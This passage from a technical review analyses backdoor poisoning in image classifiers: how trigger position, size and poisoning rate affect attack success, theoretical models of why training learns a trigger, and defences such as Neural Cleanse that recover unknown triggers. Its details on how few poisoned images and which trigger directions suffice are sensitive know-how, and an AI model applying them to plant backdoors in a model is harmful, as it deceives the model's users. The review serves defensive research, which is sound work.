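The CIFAR-10 networks had therefore learned how high in the image the patch should be, but not which side it should be on. *BackdoorBench* does not explain this. Mirroring images at random during training would have this effect, because the network would see the patch in both top corners but never at the bottom. Mirroring would explain the difference from CIFAR-100 only if the CIFAR-100 networks were trained without it.

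A ResNet uses position even though, unlike the digit network, it averages the final maps over the whole image. Many convolutional networks add a border of zeros around the picture, so the outputs of filters near the edge can depend on where the filters are applied. Abad and colleagues also conclude from their results that convolutional networks sometimes use a trigger's absolute position.

Networks can also learn a trigger whose position varies. Truong and colleagues compared a black square in a fixed position with the same square placed randomly.

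| Data set | Network | Attack success, fixed place | Attack success, random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% |
| Flowers | NasNet | 65% | 58% |
| Flowers | NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet | 74% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% |

The randomly placed square was less effective than the fixed one in all six comparisons, by 7 to 24 points. A fixed position thus makes the trigger easier to learn, but most of these networks could learn it without one.

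*BackdoorBench* also varied the strength of two triggers, a blended pattern and a sine wave, after training. Stronger triggers generally worked better. Networks trained on a weak trigger also responded to stronger versions, but those trained on a very strong trigger could fail to respond to a weak one. Similarly, the hand-built filter's bias of −3 keeps it inactive when the trigger is at half brightness.

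### Does a small network have to give up accuracy?

A network with only just enough filters for its normal task would lose some clean accuracy by learning to detect the mark. Such a loss seems unlikely for a single mark with one target label. Even Khan and Abusaqer's logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, learned such a backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy.

Abad and colleagues conclude that networks with more capacity are more vulnerable. Of their four networks, VGG has the most neurons and usually had the highest attack success, while AlexNet had the lowest. But they retrained only the last layer of VGG, whereas they retrained all three fully connected layers of AlexNet because it hardly learned the backdoor when they retrained only the last. The middle one of those three layers alone has almost 17 million weights (4,096 × 4,096), while the last layer of VGG has about 41,000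 when there are ten classes. Retraining could therefore adjust far more weights in AlexNet than in VGG, yet AlexNet still learned the backdoor less well, which capacity cannot explain. Abad and colleagues suspect, but are not certain, that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, plays a part.

The next table shows how clean accuracy differed between their clean networks and those with 2 per cent poisoning, averaged over all patch triggers.

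| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | −0.19 points | −0.77 | −0.84 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.17 | −0.36 | −0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | −0.64 | −0.32 | −2.06 |
| VGG-19 | +0.21 | −0.25 | −0.33 |

The largest drop in accuracy was for ResNet-152 on Tiny ImageNet, where it was the most accurate of the four networks. We would expect the opposite if networks lost accuracy because they lacked capacity. Many of the other changes in accuracy are no larger than the variation between networks with the same poisoning rate.

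Truong and colleagues offer a better comparison because they tested NasNet and NasNet-Mobile, a large and a small version of the same design. On Flowers, the small version learned the fixed square half as well as the large one. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 7 points, and the small version learned a sine-wave trigger better, with 79 per cent success compared with 63. Network size had no consistent effect on attack success in these tests. Each figure is an average over target classes, with a single run for each.

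Learning the backdoor also did not noticeably reduce the small version's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its attack success ranged from 16 to 79 per cent across four triggers, but its clean accuracy was 86 or 87 per cent with all four. If storing the trigger used capacity needed for the normal task, clean accuracy should have been lower in the networks that learned the trigger well.

*BackdoorBench* found that the most vulnerable architecture depends on the trigger. At 1 per cent poisoning, a patch was especially effective in VGG-19, which agrees with Abad and colleagues. But three triggers that change from image to image generally worked less well in VGG-19 than in ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. A blended pattern worked about equally well in all three. Since these networks differ in much more than size, the results do not show the effect of capacity alone. Measuring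 that effect would require training one design from scratch at several widths on the same poisoned data, which none of these studies did. A small network might also have more trouble with an all-to-all attack, because it must learn a separate combination of mark and digit for each class.

### When the network learns the trigger

Li and colleagues found that networks learned six of nine triggers within two passes through the training data at 10 per cent poisoning. The usual explanation is that a constant pattern is easier to learn than a class of varied objects. A network can predict the target label from one patch, but to recognise birds it has to deal with different species, poses and backgrounds. Some clean images are hard to learn, and their loss stays high for many passes.

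The network learned the other three attacks more slowly, although the loss still fell faster on their marked images than on clean ones. Two used triggers optimised on the network's internal features. The third was the sine wave with correct labels, which is as constant as a patch, so a constant pattern is not enough for the fastest learning. With correct labels, the network can also reduce the loss by learning the ordinary features of the target class, so it relies less on the wave. The sine wave eventually reached 99.5 per cent success, almost as much as the fast attacks, although Li and colleagues argue that stronger attacks are learned faster.

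A lower average loss also does not mean that every marked image has a low loss. After 20 passes with a patch trigger, Li and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of training images with the lowest loss. Only 26 per cent of these carried the mark on CIFAR-10, and 21 per cent on a subset of ImageNet. Random selection would have given about 10 per cent. By this stage, the network had also learned many clean images well. On a set of traffic signs, 89 per cent of the selected images carried the mark.

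They then changed the training so that the loss on an image would rise again whenever it fell below 0.5. This kept the loss on most clean images near 0.5, while the loss on marked images fell so quickly that it still dropped below that level. With this change, all the selected images carried the mark on all three data sets.

The method depends on the network learning the marked images first, which does not always happen. *BackdoorBench* used it to select 500 CIFAR-10 images in a correct-label attack with a patch. All 500 were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 10 per cent, but none were when it was 5 per cent.

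Earlier evidence against a fixed order came from a 2019 study by Shen and Sanghavi, which found that networks were more accurate on clean images early in training. Li and colleagues point out that the study tested only simple patch attacks. But their own network also learned a patch trigger within two passes, so the type of trigger cannot be the whole explanation. To explain the exceptions among its own patch attacks, *BackdoorBench* suggests that random cropping may have cut off very small patches, leaving images with a wrong label and no trigger.

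More recent work supports a distinction between strong and weak backdoors. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, found that networks learned the poisoned images first when the trigger was large and the poisoning rate high, but learned the clean images first when the link between trigger and label was made less reliable. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) tracks how much information a network's internal representations carry during training, and also reports patterns that differ between attacks.

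We would expect such a reversal from the worked example. Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth makes the backdoor take ten times as many steps to learn, while the network learns the clean images almost as quickly as before. As it learns them, the true class's lead also grows, so the mark needs a larger effect to change the prediction. The network therefore learns the backdoor first when the poisoning rate is high, and the normal task first when the rate is low enough.

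This matters for defences that treat an early drop in loss as a sign of poisoning. Guo, Pintor and colleagues list several such defences that followed the method of Li and colleagues. When they tested earlier defences against three attacks, each defence left at least one attack with a success rate above 60 per cent.

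## Mathematical explanations of why training finds the trigger

A theory of backdoors has to explain why a few hundred marked images among tens of thousands can be enough to plant one, why accuracy on clean images hardly falls, and why the trained network contains parts that respond to the mark and make it output the planted label. The worked example reproduces all three facts, but only for a single mark and convenient starting values. A theorem applies to all data and models that meet its assumptions.

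### A model with three groups of points

Seddik and Seddik replace images with random points. Each point x is a vector of d numbers. There are two classes of equal size, a source class with the label +1 and a target class with the label −1. Source points scatter around an average μ and target points around −μ. Both follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The attacker chooses a direction v of length 1 and a strength α, adds αv to a share π of the source points, and changes their label to −1. (Here π is just a share. Since half of all points are source points, the poisoning rate is π/2.)

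The classifier calculates

f(x) = w·x + (β/2) × (u·x)² + c

and its answer is the sign of f. The weights w and the constant c form an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term is a single nonlinear unit, which measures how far x extends along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by β/2. Training minimises the average of (f(x) − y)² over infinitely many points, where y is the label.

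The problem becomes simpler after rescaling the coordinates so that points within a class vary by one standard deviation in every direction. If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, only two coordinates matter: s, the position along the line between the classes, and t, the position along the trigger. Two numbers then describe the geometry:

S = √(μᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ)

A = α × √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

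S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, and A is the size of the trigger, both in standard deviations.

| Group | Share of the data | Centre (s, t) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source points | (1 − π)/2 | (S, 0) | +1 |
| Clean target points | 1/2 | (−S, 0) | −1 |
| Poisoned points | π/2 | (S, A) | −1 |

Without poison, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(S), the probability that a standard normal variable is below S. For S = 1.5, the value that Seddik and Seddik use in their plots, the accuracy is 93.3 per cent.

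### How the poison creates a detector

On clean data, training sets β to zero, because t² has the same distribution in both classes and does not help to predict the label. With poison in the data, points with a large t² are more likely to have the label −1, so β becomes negative. If u points along the trigger and π is small,

β ≈ −π × A² × (1 + 2S²) / (2 + 2S²)

The unit has now become a trigger detector. It lowers f for any point far out in the trigger's direction, which pushes the classifier's answer for that point towards the target label.

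This happens only if u overlaps with the trigger. If the two are at right angles, β is zero and the model remains a linear classifier. A random direction in d dimensions typically has 1/√d of the greatest possible overlap, which is 1/28 for a 784-pixel image of a digit. The unit's effect on a triggered point falls with the fourth power of the overlap, so a unit with a typical random direction would have about 600,000 times less effect than one that points along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik therefore compare a linear regime, where β is zero, with a feature-learning regime, where u has adapted to the trigger.

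Their theorem assumes the adapted direction and does not prove that training finds it. To check whether it does, they trained u by gradient descent, with S = 1.5 and π = 0.1. Training turned the unit towards the trigger, but less completely when the trigger was large. The overlap reached 95 per cent of its maximum for a trigger of size 4 and 64 per cent for one of size 16.

### The second power and the fourth

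In the linear regime, the poison can change only the weight on t. The size of that weight is proportional to π × A, because a share π of the source points has moved a distance A. The trigger also moves a test point by A, so it changes the point's score in proportion to π × A².

The unit uses t² instead of t, and on poisoned points t² is about A². Its strength β is therefore proportional to π × A². Multiplying by A² again at test time gives a change proportional to π × A⁴.

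The table shows the results of the exact formulas for S = 1.5 and π = 0.001, so one source point in a thousand carries the trigger. A typical clean source point has a score of 0.69, so the trigger has to lower the score by more than that to change the answer.

| Trigger size A | Change from the linear weight, linear regime | Change from the detector, feature-learning regime | Attack success, linear | Attack success, feature learning |
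|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.003 | −0.007 | 7% | 7% |
| 4 | −0.013 | −0.099 | 7% | 11% |
| 8 | −0.052 | −0.816 | 8% | 62% |
| 16 | −0.192 | −1.559 | 14% | 96% |

Doubling A from 2 to 4 makes the linear change four times as large and the detector's change about 15 times as large. The detector's growth then slows because the scores of poisoned points are already close to their label of −1, so further growth would barely reduce the loss.

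The difference between the regimes grows as the poison gets rarer. With π at 1 per cent, 60 per cent attack success requires a trigger of size 13.5 in the linear model and 4.4 in the feature-learning model. With π at 0.01 per cent, the required sizes are 135 and 13.8, which are ten times and about three times as large.

The fourth power arises because the unit squares its input, so it does not hold for feature learning in general. The output of a ReLU unit without a bias grows only in proportion to its input, so the same argument gives a second power. A ReLU unit whose bias keeps it inactive on clean data, like the hand-built filter, could need even less poison than the squaring unit, because clean data would not oppose its output weight.

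Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network on artificial data, digits, clothing and colour photographs, both with frozen features and with features that could adapt. The network with adaptable features needed a smaller trigger at every poisoning rate. This supports the general claim about feature learning, but the exponents they fitted come from the single-unit model.

Their main image results are weaker evidence than they appear. They trained the single-unit model on 10,000 random points with the same averages and covariance as real images of the digits 3 and 8. With π = 0.01 and α = 1, attack success was 97 per cent with feature learning and 15 per cent without. But clean accuracy differed, at 97 per cent with feature learning and 85 per cent without, although the theory predicts that it would be the same in both regimes. The two models must have differed in some other way too, which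 may account for part of the gap in attack success.

The theory also predicts a ceiling on attack success, which real networks exceed. For rare poison the ceiling is Φ((1 + S²)/S), or 98.5 per cent when S = 1.5. The ceiling arises because the squared loss is smallest when poisoned points score exactly −1, and ordinary variation lifts some of them back above zero. A clean accuracy of 84 per cent corresponds to S = 1 and a ceiling of 97.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, networks with about that accuracy reached at least 99.5 per cent success with three different triggers at 1 per cent poisoning. The comparison is rough because CIFAR-10 has ten classes, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the labelled class's lead grows, which would remove the ceiling.

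### Why clean accuracy hardly changes

The poison moves the boundary between the classes slightly towards the source class. With S = 1.5 and π = 0.01, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points for clean source points and rises by the same amount for clean target points. These changes nearly cancel, so average accuracy falls only by an amount proportional to π².

Accuracy within each class changes in proportion to π, so Seddik and Seddik's conclusion that a defender has no first-order trace to look for holds only for overall accuracy. The change within a class would be hard to notice in practice, since with 1,000 test points from the source class, chance alone shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

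### Directions that clean images do not use

The factor √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) in the definition of A is large when clean data vary little along the trigger. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite in their commentary, which contradicts their own formula. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) agrees with the formula and finds that the direction of least variance is the most effective trigger for linear and closely related classifiers.

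The corner of a digit image is the extreme case, because its pixels are always dark. Seddik and Seddik add 0.0001 to every variance in their digit calculation to avoid dividing by zero. This gives a corner pixel a standard deviation of 0.01, so turning it fully white makes a trigger of size 100. If S is again 1.5 and π is 1 per cent, a size of 13.5 is enough even for the linear model, which is a brightness of 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore easily learn a corner mark without feature learning, which fits the almost perfect backdoor that Khan and Abusaqer planted in logistic regression.

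*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* also reports that training with a stronger trigger raises clean accuracy. This happens only when training data are limited, so it cannot appear in a mathematical model that assumes infinite training data. Attack success peaks at a finite training trigger strength, because a very strong trigger pushes the loss on marked images into its tail, where those images hardly influence training. Experiments with a ResNet-18 showed the same patterns.

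### Room for false labels

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) makes the idea of an unused direction precise for any class of models. It defines memorization capacity, which measures how much a model could learn about inputs that never occur in clean data while still classifying all clean data correctly. This capacity is the largest k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning the labels +1 and −1 to the sets, some model in the class gives each set its assigned label and agrees with the true labels on clean data with probability 1.

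Suppose a linear classifier gives 3s a positive score and 8s a score between −12 and −1. One corner pixel is dark in every clean image, so its weight has no effect on clean scores. A weight of 13 gives every 8 with a white pixel there a positive score, so the classifier labels it a 3, while a weight of 0 leaves it labeled an 8. Because marked 8s can be given either label, the classifier's capacity is at least 1. Nine such pixels would allow nine separate triggers, each with its own label. In general, if clean images with d pixels vary in only s independent directions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least d − s.

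Manoj and Blum prove that an attack exists if the capacity is at least 1, counting only sets that the attacker's permitted triggers can produce. If the capacity is zero, no attack meets their conditions. They also give a sufficient number of marked images, up to a constant factor:

m = (V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which the class of models can give every possible combination of labels. ε is the share of marked images on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the random choice of training images spoils the attack.

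The formula does not include the number of clean images, so the poisoning rate can be arbitrarily small if there are enough marked images. Seddik and Seddik offer their theory to explain a similar finding in language models, but their formula depends on π × A⁴, so a trigger of fixed size needs a fixed share of the data. The two theories differ here because Manoj and Blum assume that training fits every example perfectly. A perfect fit has to include the marked images however rare they are, whereas least squares weighs them against the variation in the clean data. Weight decay made the share matter in the worked example for a similar reason.

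The formula greatly overestimates how many marked images an attack needs. A linear classifier on 784 pixels has a VC dimension of about 785. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, m is about 79,000 times an unspecified constant, which is more than the MNIST training set contains unless the constant is small. Khan and Abusaqer needed at most 800 marked images. The theorem explains why extra clean images need not prevent a backdoor, but it doesn't explain why so few marked images are enough.

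If clean data fill a convex region without gaps, any change to a linear boundary misclassifies some of them. The capacity is then zero, and Manoj and Blum's theorem rules out an attack. The definition is strict, because an attacker could accept one extra error in a million clean images and no user would notice. The normal distributions in Seddik and Seddik's model also leave no gaps, and the backdoor still works there.

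Even when a classifier has spare capacity, ordinary training may not use it to learn the trigger, as the failed backdoors of Cinà and colleagues showed. They penalized large weights, so the assumption of a perfect fit does not hold. In a related result, Manoj and Blum prove that no linear classifier with suitably limited weights can fit all the training images if the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes and the training set contains enough clean and marked images.

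### How one marked image affects the others

Kernel methods give a way to calculate how much one poisoned image changes the network's output for another image with the trigger. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures similarity by how much a small training step on one image changes the network's output for the other. For infinitely wide networks trained with the squared loss, this kernel stays fixed and determines the result of training. Such networks do not learn new features, so they belong to the linear regime.

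Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, add one poisoned image p with label y_p to a clean training set. The prediction for a marked test image a then changes by

(r_p · r_a) / (r_p · r_p) × (y_p − f(p))

Here f(p) is the clean model's prediction for p. The vectors r_p and r_a are the features of the two images after subtracting the part that a combination of clean training images could reproduce.

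Suppose the features are the pixels and clean images can reproduce everything except the dark corner. Then r_p and r_a both consist of the mark alone, and the fraction is 1. If the clean model gives p a score of −1 and the planted label is +1, the score of every marked image rises by 2, so one poisoned image is enough. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) proves that a single sample can suffice in linear models and in two-layer ReLU networks. It also proves that, in linear models, a sample that uses a direction absent from clean data does not change the model's behaviour on clean data.

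Ordinary poisoning of a real network takes more images. Hayase and Oh added faint vertical stripes to randomly chosen photographs of trucks and labelled them as deer, in a training set with only these two classes. Without any poison, the network labelled 5.5 per cent of striped trucks as deer. This rose to 5.9 per cent with one poisoned image, 21 per cent with 10, 79 per cent with 100 and 95 per cent with 1,000. Clean photographs also contain stripes and edges, so they can partly reproduce this trigger. The fraction in the formula is therefore probably well below 1 for many pairs of images.

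The neural tangent kernel may also explain why a backdoor spreads to images that look nothing like the poisoned ones. Hayase and Oh placed clean points of two classes along two parallel lines, with positions from −100 to 100, and had the trigger shift a point in a third direction. They added one poisoned point in the middle. With the neural tangent kernel, the trigger changed the answer for every test point of the source class. With a Laplace kernel, in which a training point's influence fades quickly with distance, it changed the answer for only one. They conjecture that neural networks are vulnerable to backdoors because training examples still influence predictions on distant inputs.

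However, a fixed kernel describes real training poorly. Hayase and Oh used different kernels to choose sets of ten poisoned images, then trained the real network on each set. The attack succeeded 23 per cent of the time with the infinite-width kernel, 11 per cent with the kernel of the untrained network, and 72 per cent with the kernel of a network already trained on clean data. Evidently, the features a network learns in training affect how it responds to poison.

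### A race between the trigger and the class features

*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) analyzes how a network's filters change during training. In its model, an image is a row of separate patches. One patch contains one of K equally common features that identify the class, and the others contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with the trigger and changes the label. The network has one layer of filters and adds up their outputs over all patches. When a filter's weighted sum z for a patch is near zero, its output is z³/3.

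Let g be the sum that a filter gives on the trigger. The slope of z³/3 is z², so early in training

rate of change of g ≈ (m/n) × ‖v‖² × g²

where m of the n training images carry the trigger and ‖v‖ is the length of the trigger vector (not fixed at 1 here). The starting value of g is proportional to ‖v‖ and to the typical size σ of the initial weights. Solving the equation, and leaving out constants, gives the time until the filter has learned the trigger:

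time for the trigger = n / (m × σ × ‖v‖³)

The same calculation for a class feature of length ‖u‖ gives

time for a class feature = n × K / ((n − m) × σ × ‖u‖³)

The factor K arises because each class feature appears in only one in K images, while all marked images share the same trigger. This makes precise the usual explanation that a constant pattern is easier to learn than a varied class of objects.

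With ten class features, 1 per cent poisoning and a trigger as strong as a class feature, the trigger takes 9.9 times as long to learn as a class feature. A trigger twice as strong takes only 1.2 times as long, because doubling the strength divides the learning time by eight. At 10 per cent poisoning, the network learns even the weaker trigger slightly before the class features. This fits the finding by Guo, Pintor and colleagues that networks learned the poisoned images first when the trigger was large and the poisoning rate high.

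The calculation ignores noise and assumes that the trigger hardly resembles any class feature. Even a simple trigger can resemble one, as with the crossing of an 8 in the worked example. The network in the calculation also adds up its filter outputs without regard to position, whereas a real digit network can use position to tell the trigger from a stroke. Training changes only the filters, and all the output weights stay at 1.

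The activation function also affects how much a weak initial response to the trigger slows learning. In Li and Liu's network, a filter that starts with a tenth of the usual response to the trigger takes ten times as long to learn it. In the worked example, where a ReLU filter and its output weight grow together, starting values ten times smaller add only about 1,030 steps. The theories also predict different responses to a reversed trigger that darkens pixels where the original brightens them. Seddik and Seddik's squaring unit would still push towards the target label, a filter in Li and Liu's network would push away from it, and a ReLU filter that had learned the original trigger would usually stay inactive. Stamping the reversed pattern on grey images would therefore show which model is closest to a particular trained network.

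### When detection is possible in principle

Manoj and Blum also prove that a learner can detect poisoning under certain conditions. The learner must be given the set of possible triggers, none of which changes what an image shows. It then searches for a classifier that gives each training image its label whichever trigger is added. If a poisoned 8 is labeled 3, no classifier can do this for both the poisoned image and clean 8s like it, because adding the trigger to a clean 8 could produce the poisoned image. The lowest achievable loss therefore stays high when there is enough poison, and the learner can reject the training set. If the loss is low, the resulting classifier resists every trigger in the given set.

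In Manoj and Blum's digit experiment, the training loss under worst-case changes did rise with the share of poisoned images. But the theorem also requires enough data and a way to find the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss, and they note that finding it may be computationally intractable. The user of a downloaded model has no training set to test this way.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to show that someone who deliberately constructs a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient method can find. Their result does not apply to backdoors that arise from ordinary poisoning.

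## Attempts to recover an unknown trigger from the network

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the trigger and looked for the parts of the network that respond to it. They could easily be wrong without noticing, because some of a network's many neurons will respond to almost any mark. In blind recovery, someone who has only the network and some clean images must work out what the trigger looks like. This is a stricter test, because a wrong theory of the backdoor will usually lead to a wrong trigger. Guessing hardly helps, because a 3-by-3 patch of black and white cells has 512 possible patterns and 676 possible positions in a digit image, which makes 346,112 candidates.

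Universal adversarial patches change the labels that clean networks assign, so a pattern that changes the label is not necessarily a planted trigger. Recovery methods therefore have to rely on an assumption about how planted triggers differ from these patches.

### The smallest mask for each label

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) assume that a planted trigger is unusually small. Making a clean network classify every digit as a 1 would require changing much of each picture, but if the network has a backdoor for the label 1, changing the few pixels of the trigger is enough.

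Their method describes a candidate trigger by a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x:

x'_ij = (1 − m_ij) × x_ij + m_ij × Δ_ij

For each label y_t, gradient descent then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(y_t, f(x')) + λ × Σ m_ij

over a set of clean images. The first term is low when the altered images receive the label y_t, and the second is low when the mask is small. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the pattern still changes the label of more than 99 per cent of the images.

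The search produces one mask per label, and an outlier test then compares their sizes. Suppose it gives these sizes for ten digits:

| Label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 58 | 12 | 49 | 55 | 63 | 52 | 70 | 60 | 41 | 66 |

The median is 56.5. The distances from the median range from 1.5 to 44.5, and their own median, the median absolute deviation, is 7. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 10.4, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. The outlier score of label 1 is then

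(56.5 − 12) / 10.4 = 4.3

The method flags a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. Label 8 also has a fairly small mask, but its score of 1.5 is too low to be flagged. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, label 1 would score only 2.6, because its small mask lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The target label scored above 3 in every backdoored network, and no label in a clean network reached 2. In two of the backdoored networks, the test also flagged labels that had no backdoor, including 23 in a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels. If the mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 of that network's labels would fall below the threshold by chance. But the clean version had no flagged labels, so chance may not be the whole explanation.

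### Why the recovered pattern differs from the planted one

Wang, Yao and colleagues had planted backdoors in four of the networks, using a white square in the bottom right corner of the image as the trigger. The other two networks came from a different research group, which had designed each trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons and then retrained the network. The table compares the planted triggers with the recovered ones. The last three columns give the average activation of the 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most to the backdoor.

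| Network | Planted mask size | Recovered mask size | Activation, clean images | Activation, recovered trigger | Activation, planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 42.9 | 270 | 304 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 137 | 1,004 | 1,172 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 | 5.38 | 19.3 | 25.9 |
| Faces, square designed for chosen neurons | 3,481 | 311 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.1 |
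| Faces, text and symbol designed for chosen neurons | 3,598 | 574 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 14.0 |

Each of the six recovered triggers changed the label of more than 97.5 per cent of images. In the first four networks, they appeared in the right place and looked roughly like the white square, but some had missing pixels or the wrong colours. In the last two, they appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different.

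Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The network may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the trigger, and the penalty on mask size removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

The hand-built detector from the worked example shows both effects. Its filter adds up the five bright cells of the trigger, subtracts 3, and passes the result to the target logit with weight w. In the dark corner of a digit, a mask value of 0.8 with a white pattern gives a brightness of 0.8. If s is the total mask value over the five bright cells, the label changes when

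w × (s − 3) > 12, or s > 3 + 12/w

The smallest mask has a size of about 4.7 when w = 7 and about 3.9 when w = 13. The search would leave out the trigger's four dark cells because the corner is already dark there. The recovered mask covers only as much of the attacker's 3-by-3 pattern as is needed to change the network's output.

The network therefore stores a condition that many patterns can meet, and the search returns the smallest such pattern. This recovered trigger can rely on partly different neurons from the planted one. In a network whose square trigger was designed to activate chosen neurons, Wang, Yao and colleagues deleted 30 per cent of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1 per cent, but the planted trigger still succeeded 87.3 per cent of the time.

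For the white squares, the recovered pattern was close enough to the planted one to help remove the backdoor. Wang, Yao and colleagues stamped the recovered pattern on some training images, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned each network for a single pass. The planted square's success rate then fell to between 0.1 and 6.7 per cent, whereas fine-tuning on clean images alone left it above 93 per cent.

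In another test, they planted nine triggers in a traffic-sign network, each a white square at a different position in the image, all with the same target label. A single search recovered only one. But three rounds of searching and fine-tuning reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5 per cent, so removing one trigger must have weakened others. We would expect this if the network used the same convolutional filters for several positions.

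If the trigger works only on images from one class, Wang, Yao and colleagues instead search for a separate mask for each pair of original and target class, which takes 90 searches for ten digits. This worked on a digit network with one such backdoor. An all-to-all attack would also require a search by pairs, because the trigger does not send every image to the same label. The outlier test is less reliable when the trigger is large or many labels have backdoors.

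### Exciting neurons one at a time

Artificial Brain Stimulation, a method from 2019, takes a clean image, sets one neuron's activation to a series of values while leaving the rest of the layer unchanged, and records the logits. If raising the activation gives the same label the highest logit whatever the image shows, the method treats the neuron as suspect. It then searches for a pixel pattern that activates the neuron and checks whether adding this pattern to clean images changes the labels the network assigns them.

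This assumes that a single neuron can produce the planted label, as the detector in the worked example can. If several neurons produce it together, the method may have to raise one neuron's activation to several times its usual level before the label changes. But raising the activation of a neuron that normally recognises the loop of a 0 by that much might also change the label, which makes it hard to distinguish the backdoor from an ordinary class feature.

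The removal experiments described earlier suggest that the assumption fits Wu and Wang's digit network better than the vision transformers. The backdoor depended on very few filters in the digit network, whereas its effect was spread over many neurons in the transformers.

### Searching among features instead of pixels

A trigger that slightly warps the whole image has no small mask. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, therefore look for a simple pattern in the network's activations. They assume that the trigger sets certain neurons to roughly fixed values and that the target label follows regardless of the other neurons. If a is the activation vector of the last convolutional layer, m a mask over its neurons and t the fixed values, the backdoor is active wherever

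m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If the mask selects neurons 5 and 9, with values of 3 and 4, then every image that produces these two activations receives the target label.

Many activation patterns might meet this condition without corresponding to any real image. The search therefore also trains a small network F that alters images, and takes t from the activations that the altered images produce. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the selected activations must vary little from image to image, and the mask must be small. The method reports a backdoor if inserting the values t makes the classifier assign the target label to more than 80 per cent of clean images.

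Wang, Mei and colleagues support their assumption with plots of six backdoored networks, in which the selected neurons had similar activations on most triggered images. But they used triggered images to select these neurons, which made a clear pattern in the plots more likely. Their removal test is better evidence. After recovering a mask, they reversed the sign of the selected activations, which reduced attack success to an average of 0.26 per cent and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

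Recovery methods were also compared on networks with the warping trigger. One was TABOR, which adds further penalties to the Neural Cleanse objective. Each test used ten backdoored and ten clean networks, so guessing would classify about ten of the twenty correctly.

| Method | Digit networks classified correctly, of 20 | Traffic-sign networks classified correctly, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 11 | 10 |
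| Artificial Brain Stimulation | 15 | 15 |
| Search among features | 18 | 18 |

TABOR did no better than guessing, as we would expect, because it looks for a small patch and the trigger has none. The feature search beat Artificial Brain Stimulation by only three networks in each test. Wang, Mei and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93 per cent across all their data sets and attacks.

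### Can people recognise the recovered trigger?

A recovered pattern may set off the backdoor without revealing what the attacker planted. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether people could identify the trigger from the recovered pictures. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley or a clownfish, placed at random positions. Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were objects already in the photographs. For example, the researchers relabelled some pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

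Nine methods then produced pictures of each trigger. Casper and colleagues gave the methods the target class, which Neural Cleanse has to infer. They showed each method's ten best pictures to 100 people, who tried to identify the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives average scores for five of the methods and for the combination.

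| Source of the pictures | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature maximisation, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature maximisation, target logit | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patches, optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Adversarial patches, made with an image generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

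No single method reached 50 per cent overall, even though choosing from eight options is much easier than naming an unknown trigger. Patches from an image generator did best, probably because a generator tends to produce shapes that people recognise. The survey measured only what the patterns looked like, so TABOR's patterns may still have set off the backdoors despite its low score.

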